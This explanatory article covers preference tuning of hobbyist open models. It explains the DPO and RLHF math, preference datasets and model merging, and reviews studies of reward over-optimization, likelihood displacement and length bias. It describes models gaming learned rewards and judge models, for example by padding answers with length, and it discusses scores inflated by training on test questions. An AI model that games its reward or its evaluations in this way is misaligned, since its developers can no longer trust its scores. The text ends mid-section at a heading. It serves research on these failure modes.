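# What community preference-tuned open models show about reward hacking and sycophancy

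## How hobbyists make preference-tuned models, and the public record they leave

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Since 2023 companies such as Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, and hobbyists and small teams have downloaded them, trained them further and put the results online. Most of these downloads and uploads go through the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts models and datasets.

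Much of that further training is preference tuning. A developer takes pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or an automated system has marked one answer as better, and trains the model to favour answers like the better ones. This can make a chatbot more useful. It can also lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure that training optimizes without doing better at what the measure is meant to track, and to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

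Community models offer unusual evidence about reward hacking and sycophancy because their weights are public and their preference data often is too, which is rarely true of commercial chatbots. But their makers trained them for their own purposes and changed several things at once, so the evidence is observational, not experimental. How much we can learn from it depends on how people make these models and what they document along the way.

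### One model, from download to leaderboard

NeuralHermes-2.5 is a good example because its maker published every step. Labonne (2024), in *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization*, started from OpenHermes-2.5. A developer known as Teknium had made that model from Mistral-7B, a base model with about seven billion weights from the French company Mistral AI. A base model can only continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Teknium used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example requests and answers until it imitates the answers. Other hobbyists start from a company's "instruct" model, which has usually already had both SFT and preference tuning.

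Labonne then preference-tuned the model using direct preference optimization (DPO) and orca_dpo_pairs, a public dataset from Intel. The job took about an hour on one A100, a data-centre chip that anyone can rent. To fit the model on the chip, Labonne loaded it in compressed form and used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Intel's recipe ran for 1,000 steps. After a few trial runs, Labonne cut this to 200 and made each adjustment ten times smaller. At 16 pairs a step, the model trained on 3,200 of the 12,900 pairs.

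The training loss fell almost to zero within 50 steps, and the model soon ranked the preferred answer first every time. Labonne took this as a good sign, but added that the difference between the preferred and rejected answers might be "too obvious".

After uploading the weights, Labonne entered the model in the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open models by their scores on public tests. A few days later, NeuralHermes averaged 6.7 points higher than its parent, with much of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's card, Hugging Face's *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, reports much smaller gains on other test suites that Teknium ran, from 43.07 to 43.62 per cent on AGIEval and from 73.12 to 73.25 per cent on GPT4All.

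### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its formula is easier to follow from there. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out both. In RLHF, developers begin with SFT. They then collect judgments on pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer $y$ to a request $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

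$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

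In the final stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for request $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the model, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with weights $\phi$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from that copy's. Beta ($\beta$)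 sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a lower value lets the model move further from the copy to increase its reward.

DPO removes the reward model by algebra. The objective above has an exact best solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a file of pairs:

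$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log k(y_w)-\log k(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad k(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). The average is over all the pairs in the file, and the ratio $k(y)$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. Training lowers the loss by increasing the winner's ratio relative to the loser's.

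Labonne prints a pair from Intel's dataset that shows this. The request is for a sentence of about fifteen words on a restaurant, Midsummer House, based on a short list of facts. The chosen answer, from an OpenAI model, is one plain sentence of 18 words. The rejected answer, from Meta's Llama 2, opens with "Sure!" and a line of preamble, then gives a 28-word sentence that ends with a mention of delicious dishes, which are not among the facts.

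Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −40. Before the first step, the model being tuned is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Some steps later, the tuned model's values are −28 and −48. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 8, a gap of 10. With $\beta=0.1$, Labonne's setting, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls to $-\log(0.731)=0.313$. With $\beta=0.05$, the same gap would leave the loss at 0.474, and the gap would have to reach 20 to bring it down to 0.313, which is why a lower beta moves a model further from the reference.

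The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' values, so −33 and −53 would give the same loss even though the chosen answer had become less probable than before. The formula also doesn't include the reason for the preference. The two answers differ in brevity, accuracy and the presence of "Sure!", and a model can lower its loss by learning any of these differences.

Hobbyists adopted DPO because it is inexpensive to run and works without much tuning. Labonne had found PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, unstable, hard to reproduce and expensive. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post by one of the developers of Tülu 2, the DPO loss function takes four to six lines of code. The post describes Zephyr, a tune of Mistral-7B, as the first DPO model to attract wide attention. The Tülu 2 team copied Zephyr's settings to a model ten times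 the size, and the first run worked. Such copying is common, which means that many models share not only data but also choices that nobody tested separately.

### Where the preference pairs come from

Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so most public datasets don't use them. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs uses no judgments at all. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote the preferred answers, and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The label records which model wrote the answer, so the stronger model's answer is marked as preferred even when it is worse.

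The ratings in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr and Tülu 2, come from a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. The judge, GPT-4, rated answers from 17 models to more than 60,000 prompts. For Nectar, which a Berkeley group released in late 2023, GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. The Tülu 3 preference set pools more than seven collections, including UltraFeedback, so a model tuned on "Tülu data" has also been trained on GPT-4's judgments. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, instead uses people's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

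Preference pairs can also be made from multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's *mistral 7b qlora dpo* page describes a model whose maker paired each question's right answer with each of its wrong ones, because this "matches the evaluation protocol exactly".

For years nobody could say which of these datasets worked best, because each came with its own model and settings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open datasets under the same training settings. The team gave two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the same SFT and then applied DPO with each dataset. The table shows the average score on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. Its last row is UltraMix, a selection the team made from all five datasets.

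| Preference data | Size | Source of the preference | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu mix | 272,898 pairs | Several, including GPT-4 scores | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | Community datasets, filtered by score | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scores | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings | 50.44 | 57.02 |
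| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | Working code against code with planted bugs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| UltraMix | about 190,000 pairs | Selection from the five above | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The Tülu mix came first among the original datasets on both models, but it is by far the largest, and the design does not separate the effect of size from that of quality. A dataset's effect also depends on the model. The code pairs cut Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05 but left Qwen's almost unchanged. Someone who had seen only the Llama result would have blamed the drop on the data alone.

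Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels by scoring both answers in every pair with an independent reward model. In each of the four general datasets, the rejected answer scored higher in 20 to 30 per cent of pairs. The reward model is itself a product of preference data and can be wrong, so this share can't be read as an error rate. The disagreements still carry some information, because dropping those pairs from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, raised the average score by 0.72 points on Llama and 0.37 on Qwen. All 14 tests have answers that a program can check, so the study provides evidence about skill but almost none about tone, length or flattery.

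### Merging

A hobbyist can also make a new model without training anything. A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models, usually with a free program called MergeKit. The simplest way is a weighted average, which *SimMerge* (2026) defines as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\theta_2$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are matching blocks of weights from the two parents and $\alpha$ is the share of the second. The program repeats this for every block in the network. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.30 in the other, an even merge sets it to 0.25.

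It is odd that this works at all. Average two networks that started from different random weights and the result is usually useless, because the same position in each network does a different job. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain the exception. Models tuned from one base keep the roles their units had in that base, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the models stay in the same low region of the loss. They give a bound for an even merge:

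$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\le\tfrac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

The left side is how much worse the merge is than its parents on average. On the right, $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last factor is the squared distance between the parents, so halving the distance reduces the worst case to a quarter.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats each block of weights as an arrow and turns one arrow towards the other instead of cutting straight across. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation of the weighted average becomes

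$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\theta_1\sin\big((1-\alpha)\Omega\big)+\theta_2\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the arrows, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only the first parent) to 1 (only the second). SLERP is meant to preserve length. Two arrows of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have an average of length 0.87, while SLERP returns an arrow of length 1. As $\Omega$ shrinks, the multipliers of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ approach $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the same as in the plain average. The choice between the methods therefore matters less for closely related models than the attention hobbyists give it suggests.

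SLERP merges only two models at a time, so with three models the result depends on the order in which they are merged. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) leaves SLERP out of its main comparison partly for this reason. Other popular methods, such as TIES, first discard small weight changes and resolve cases where the parent models moved a weight in opposite directions.

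Merging needs so little computing that people automated it. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, by kosti, describes Labonne's "automerger", which picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, chose a merging method at random with unequal odds, and combined the models with the same settings each time. Some of those models were already merges, and a model trained on test questions could pass its inflated scores on to the merged model.

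### How many there are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on the Hub. The figure includes image generators, speech recognizers and classifiers as well as language models, and many entries have almost no users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Among models created and downloaded between August 2024 and August 2025, those made by individuals with no declared affiliation drew about a third of the downloads.

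No similar count exists for preference tuning. The Hub's link from a model to its parent shows that someone fine-tuned the model, but not whether they used examples or preferences. The best-known figure comes from March 2024, when Park and colleagues noted that nine of the ten leading models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had been trained with DPO. Hugging Face has since closed that leaderboard, so nobody can repeat the observation. In late 2025, Djuhera and colleagues still called DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference tuning.

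Merges were prominent on the leaderboard but scarce elsewhere, and Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other derived models. Professional developers now use the technique too. Song and Zheng, who work at Tencent, describe it in 2026 as a mainstream part of language-model development, and the developers of *Querit-Reranker*, a model that sorts search results, used SLERP to combine models from their own training runs into the one they deploy.

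### Three kinds of open model, and what each leaves behind

The term "open models" covers work by hobbyists, by research teams that publish everything, and by companies that publish only the weights.

Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release weights and usually a technical report, but not their preference data. When users mocked Llama 2 for too much RLHF, they were judging Meta's choices, and no outsider could look up which preference pairs had produced the behaviour. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

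By contrast, fully open recipes include the data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Tülu and OLMo this way, and Hugging Face does the same with SmolLM. An outsider can compare the SFT checkpoint with the preference-tuned model that followed it to see what the last stage changed, which is the closest thing to a control in the community record. Djuhera and colleagues relied on this access to repeat their comparison on SFT checkpoints of OLMo, SmolLM and other open models.

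Hobbyist models fall in between. They commonly have public weights and a named public dataset, but how much else is documented depends on one person's habits. NeuralHermes is among the best documented: its card lists the parent model, the dataset, every training setting and the scores, and links to the code and the training log. But Labonne mentions the trial runs in the tutorial and not on the card, and the script saved no intermediate checkpoints, so nobody can trace how the model's behaviour changed over the 200 training steps.

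Most model cards hold less. Laufer and colleagues found cards on 67 per cent of the Hub's models. Cards shrink by about half from parent to child, and about 30 per cent of derived models have a card whose text marks it as automatically generated. The card for *mistral-7b-sft-dpo* on Hugging Face describes the model as "a fine-tuned version of None" because the software filled in a blank. A typical merge, such as *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* on Hugging Face, consists of 16 gigabytes of files with a one-kilobyte card and a 433-byte recipe file. The recipe is still valuable because MergeKit recipes name the parents and their proportions, so a reader can trace the merge's lineage, the chain of models and datasets from which it descends.

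Each model page also has a discussion section, where users report faults that no benchmark covers. These threads show that someone noticed a problem, but not how often it occurs or what caused it.

Sometimes readers avoid a false conclusion about a model only because its maker disclosed what went wrong. One developer followed Labonne's recipe on a smaller chip and uploaded the result under the NeuralHermes name. Its card, *Model Card for NeuralHermes 2.5* on Hugging Face, lists the same parent model and the same Intel dataset. Further down, the developer explains that training stopped after two steps, when the chip ran out of memory.

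## How training on preferences overshoots its target

The copy of NeuralHermes trained for only two steps can hardly differ from its parent. The more serious failure is over-optimization, where a model trained for enough steps, or with a low enough beta, can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse.

Preference training overshoots because developers can't train a model on the true quality of its answers. They use a score from a reward model, which learns from thousands of compared pairs and rates some answers too high and others too low. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between true quality and the learned score the "proxy gap". Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer optimizes,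 the more of these overrated answers the model finds.

Overrating alone doesn't make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which the learned score equals true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

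$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of the reward model's errors is a third of the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings an average gain of 0.75 points in quality, so quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as training goes on. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the model being trained drifts towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

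### The curves from 2022, and a revision

Collecting enough human judgments to measure a fall in quality is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true measure of quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each small model, recording the scores from both the small model and the gold model along the way.

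They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights: the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Either way, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimization against the learned score continued. Writing $d$ for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the team fitted

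$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between methods and reward models. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at zero at $d=a/b$. Because $d$ is a square root, the whole gain has gone by four times the divergence at which it was greatest. On the reinforcement-learning curve, it takes about 7.4 times. The team settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where it still held.

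Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement. A larger language model gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

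Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for divergence (a higher beta) made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the score was the same as without the penalty. Raising the penalty in their experiment therefore had the same effect as stopping sooner, though they warn that this could depend heavily on their other settings.

The gold model's labels are correct by definition. Real labels can also differ from what people want, so the experiment leaves out a second source of error. The community's datasets contain this error because GPT-4 supplied many of their labels.

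The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion weights, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory limits the gain $\Delta$ over the starting model to

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

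Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the divergence from the starting model, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. While $K is smaller than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model raises the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the data set the limit and further movement only adds risk. Adding comparisons raises the limit very slowly. With $p=1$, going from a thousand to a million raises it by 38 per cent.

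In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The slow growth also persisted when noisy labelling reversed a third of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers but did not train a language model against the rewards, so whether the law holds for fine-tuning is an open question.

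### The same shape in DPO

DPO can overshoot its target even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Its loss uses the model's own log-ratios, scaled by beta, as rewards. The model being trained is therefore also the reward model, and any error in the reward directly affects its answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights and seven values of beta. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. This measure is weaker than a true gold score because a judge model has its own biases.

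With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as beta decreased and the models moved further from the reference model. At low beta, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no over-optimization under IPO.

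IPO's advantage may come from penalizing a gap between the two answers that grows beyond a set size, whereas DPO's loss can always fall a little further if the gap widens. But SLiC's loss also stops rewarding a wider gap, and SLiC did about as badly as DPO, so a built-in stopping point may not be enough.

The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted the new curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence that the curves rise and then fall than that this particular equation describes them.

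Rafailov and colleagues also checked the numbers that a developer sees during training. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. Labonne had taken perfect ranking on NeuralHermes as a good sign, but in these experiments it would have been almost no indication of a high win rate.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

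DPO can also fail in a way that reinforcement learning against a reward model does not. Its loss rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both become less probable. Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes", "No" or "Never", and its only training pair marks "No" as better than "Never". If training makes both of those less probable, "Yes" becomes more probable even though it is not in the pair.

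| Answer | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 10% | 5.5% | 79% |

In both outcomes, "No" goes from twice as likely as "Never" to twenty times as likely, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. DPO therefore doesn't favor A over B, even though a model with outcome B now usually gives the opposite of the answer it was meant to learn.

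Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment* and named it likelihood displacement. They trained three small open models on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. Some cases were harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" and similar variants.

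This happens because a language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state by a stored vector for that word, and a higher score makes the word more probable. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the internal state along the difference between their vectors. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour a word with a different meaning. As a simplification, suppose each vector is a single number measuring negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The internal state is then also a single number, and the only way to favour "No" over "Never" is to lower it. Lowering it by 1 reduces the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

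Preference training can also have the opposite of its intended effect on longer answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They traced the fall to training pairs whose two answers had similar representations inside the model, and removing those pairs prevented it.

Pal and colleagues had proposed a different fix earlier in 2024, in their paper on the Smaug models. Their loss, DPO-Positive, adds a term that discourages the model from making the preferred answer less probable. Razin and colleagues found that adding a term of this kind helped less than removing the similar pairs. They also showed that displacement can happen without the long answers or many training pairs that earlier explanations had blamed.

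The drop also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out test data and found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell sharply.

But a fall in the probability of preferred answers is not always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this probability and found the familiar rise followed by a decline, so some loss of probability accompanied the improvement. They argue that this is expected when SFT has already trained the reference model on the preferred answers, because almost any change then makes those answers less likely. This explanation fits some recipes better than others, since many developers use different datasets for SFT and DPO. In 2023, Interconnects likewise described falling rewards in a DPO log as normal.

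When the preferred answer loses probability, the damage depends on which answers gain it, and the preference pairs don't determine that. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example. If one pair marks A as better than B and another marks B as better than A, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two the same probability. The model can do this by giving each 50 per cent, or by giving each 1 per cent and an unrated answer C the other 98.

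### What the community saw

Zephyr's results seem to contradict the curves. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that after one pass over the UltraFeedback pairs, the model ranked every training pair correctly, a sign of strong overfitting. The released model was trained for three passes, yet it scored higher than a model trained for one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the score rose from 7.00 to 7.34. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 86.07 to 90.60 per cent.

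Overfitting is not the same as over-optimization, however, since a model can memorize the rankings in its training pairs while its answers are still improving. Zephyr's learning rate, the size of each adjustment, was very small at 0.0000005. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needed "surprisingly low learning rates". The laboratory curves measure training by divergence from the starting model, not by passes over the data, so three passes in tiny steps may have left Zephyr on the part of the curve that is still rising. But when SFT had run for more than one pass, longer DPO training did make the model worse.

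The scores are weak evidence of quality. GPT-4 rated the pairs that Zephyr trained on and also graded its tests, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours long-winded answers and models trained on its own output. According to Interconnects, differences of this size on MT-Bench are often within the noise.

The same post also reports that when the Tülu 2 team trained its 70-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first pass, 4 in the second and hardly at all in the third. This is consistent with a curve nearing its peak. DPO also badly hurt both Zephyr's and Tülu 2's results on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. So the GPT-4 score rose while at least one skill it didn't measure got worse, which is closer to the laboratory result than the headline scores suggest.

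Reports on beta are harder to interpret, partly because they conflict. The Zephyr paper gives a beta of 0.1. In eengad's *Question*, a Hugging Face thread about a small Gemma model tuned on the Zephyr recipe, the model's maker says the original recipe used 0.01 and links to the published settings file. The Gemma model scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, up from 4.22 before DPO, so the low value did no visible harm to that score. Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and another method, KTO, at ten beta values from 0.01 to 0.9, and reports in its notes, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, that 0.01 can work well in certain configurations.

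Another developer, BramVanroy (2024), trained a model with the Zephyr settings (beta at 0.01 and one pass through the data) on pairs whose preferred answers came from GPT-4 Turbo and whose rejected answers came from a weaker model. The model ranked 99.5 per cent of pairs correctly and had a loss of 0.013 on held-out pairs, but in use it often wrote a word or two and then endless slashes and asterisks.

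The loss gives some idea of how far this model had moved from the reference. At a beta of 0.01, a loss of 0.013 requires an average gap of more than 430 between the two log-ratios, compared with 10 in the worked example for NeuralHermes. The low beta, the huge shift and the near-perfect training figures alongside useless output all fit the findings of Rafailov and colleagues.

Other details fit less well. The fault came back after BramVanroy cut the learning rate to a fifth, dropped one of the two datasets and shortened the texts. Another user had seen the same behaviour in Mistral-7B after too many passes over the data, which agrees with the curves. But that user had also seen it with beta above 0.5, which doesn't agree, because a high beta should keep a model close to its starting point. Others blamed the data. They argued that if the opening words are enough to tell GPT-4's answer from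 the weaker model's, a model can get a low loss from the first few tokens alone and learn nothing useful about the rest. That would explain why the text broke down where it did, but nobody in the thread tested this.

Hobbyists' rules about the number of passes vary just as much. Mayflower's *Fine-tuning German LLMs with Model Merging and DPO for Improving Customer Support* advises three passes in a comment beside the settings, because two are too few and little happens after the third. Its learning rate is ten times Zephyr's, but the two rates aren't comparable because Mayflower used LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights. A rule about passes means little without the learning rate, beta and data used with it. None of these reports gives the divergence from the starting model, which would put them all on one scale.

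### Three meanings of "reward hacking"

The user who had seen the garbled output before called it "reward hacking", meaning the model had learned to assign some tokens a falsely high reward. People also use the phrase for two other things, and the evidence for each is different.

A model exploits a learned reward during training by learning to produce answers that the reward model, or the reward implicit in DPO, overrates. All the curves above describe this. Detecting it requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward, and seeing it start requires checkpoints from different stages of training.

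A chatbot can exploit the model judge or human voters comparing finished chatbots by matching preferences of theirs that diverge from quality. Training need not cause this. A developer who makes twenty versions and publishes the one GPT-4 rates highest has optimized against GPT-4, even though the selection adjusts no weights, much as best-of-$n$ does by selecting among answers.

When a model has trained on the test questions, its score overstates how well it can answer new ones. This involves no mistaken preference, and the marking may be perfectly accurate. Fresh questions of the same difficulty will expose the problem, but they won't reveal a judge's preference for long answers.

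Wang and colleagues treat all three as reward hacking because each exploits an imperfect proxy for what people want. That is reasonable as theory, but it makes a field report hard to interpret, because one score can reflect more than one of them. When GPT-4 has both rated the training pairs and graded the test, a habit that GPT-4 overrates will raise both the learned reward and the test score. Interconnects suggested counting this overlap as a form of contamination too. Separating the effects would require grading the same answers again with a judge that had no part in making the training data.

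## Why preference-tuned models write longer answers

Length is the easiest of these behaviors to study because a program can count tokens without a judge. Park and colleagues measured how answer length grows under DPO in early 2024, when most work on the problem concerned RLHF with a separate reward model. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human judgments, one of conversations with an assistant and one of short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on each set with beta values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each resulting model.

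Human judges favoured longer answers only slightly. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens in the dialogue data and 37.9 in the summaries, while rejected ones averaged 75.7 and 35.2. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Models trained with a lower beta wrote longer answers.

### How a small bias grows

Part of the growth in length follows from the RLHF objective. Its best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies any difference in reward. Suppose a judge who sees two equally good answers picks the longer one 52 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer's reward is then higher by $\log(52/48)=0.08$. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the best solution at $\beta=0.1$ writes the longer one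 $e^{0.8}=2.2$ times as often, or 69 per cent of the time. At $\beta=0.05$, the share is 83 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that judges favour. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to the answers in UltraFeedback and simulated annotators who favoured some kinds of name over others. One model used both kinds equally often at first, but after DPO it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

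This doesn't explain why answers grew longer than those in the data. To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the reward implicit in DPO, which is beta times an answer's log-ratio. On the dataset's own answers, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward. The length bias appeared mainly on answers outside the preference data, as Gao and colleagues had suggested for ordinary reward models. A developer who tested the reward only on the preference pairs would have missed this bias.

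Length may also explain why performance often peaks early in DPO training. In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. After that, only length and divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 overrates, and then failed to learn subtler features.

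### A loss with a length penalty

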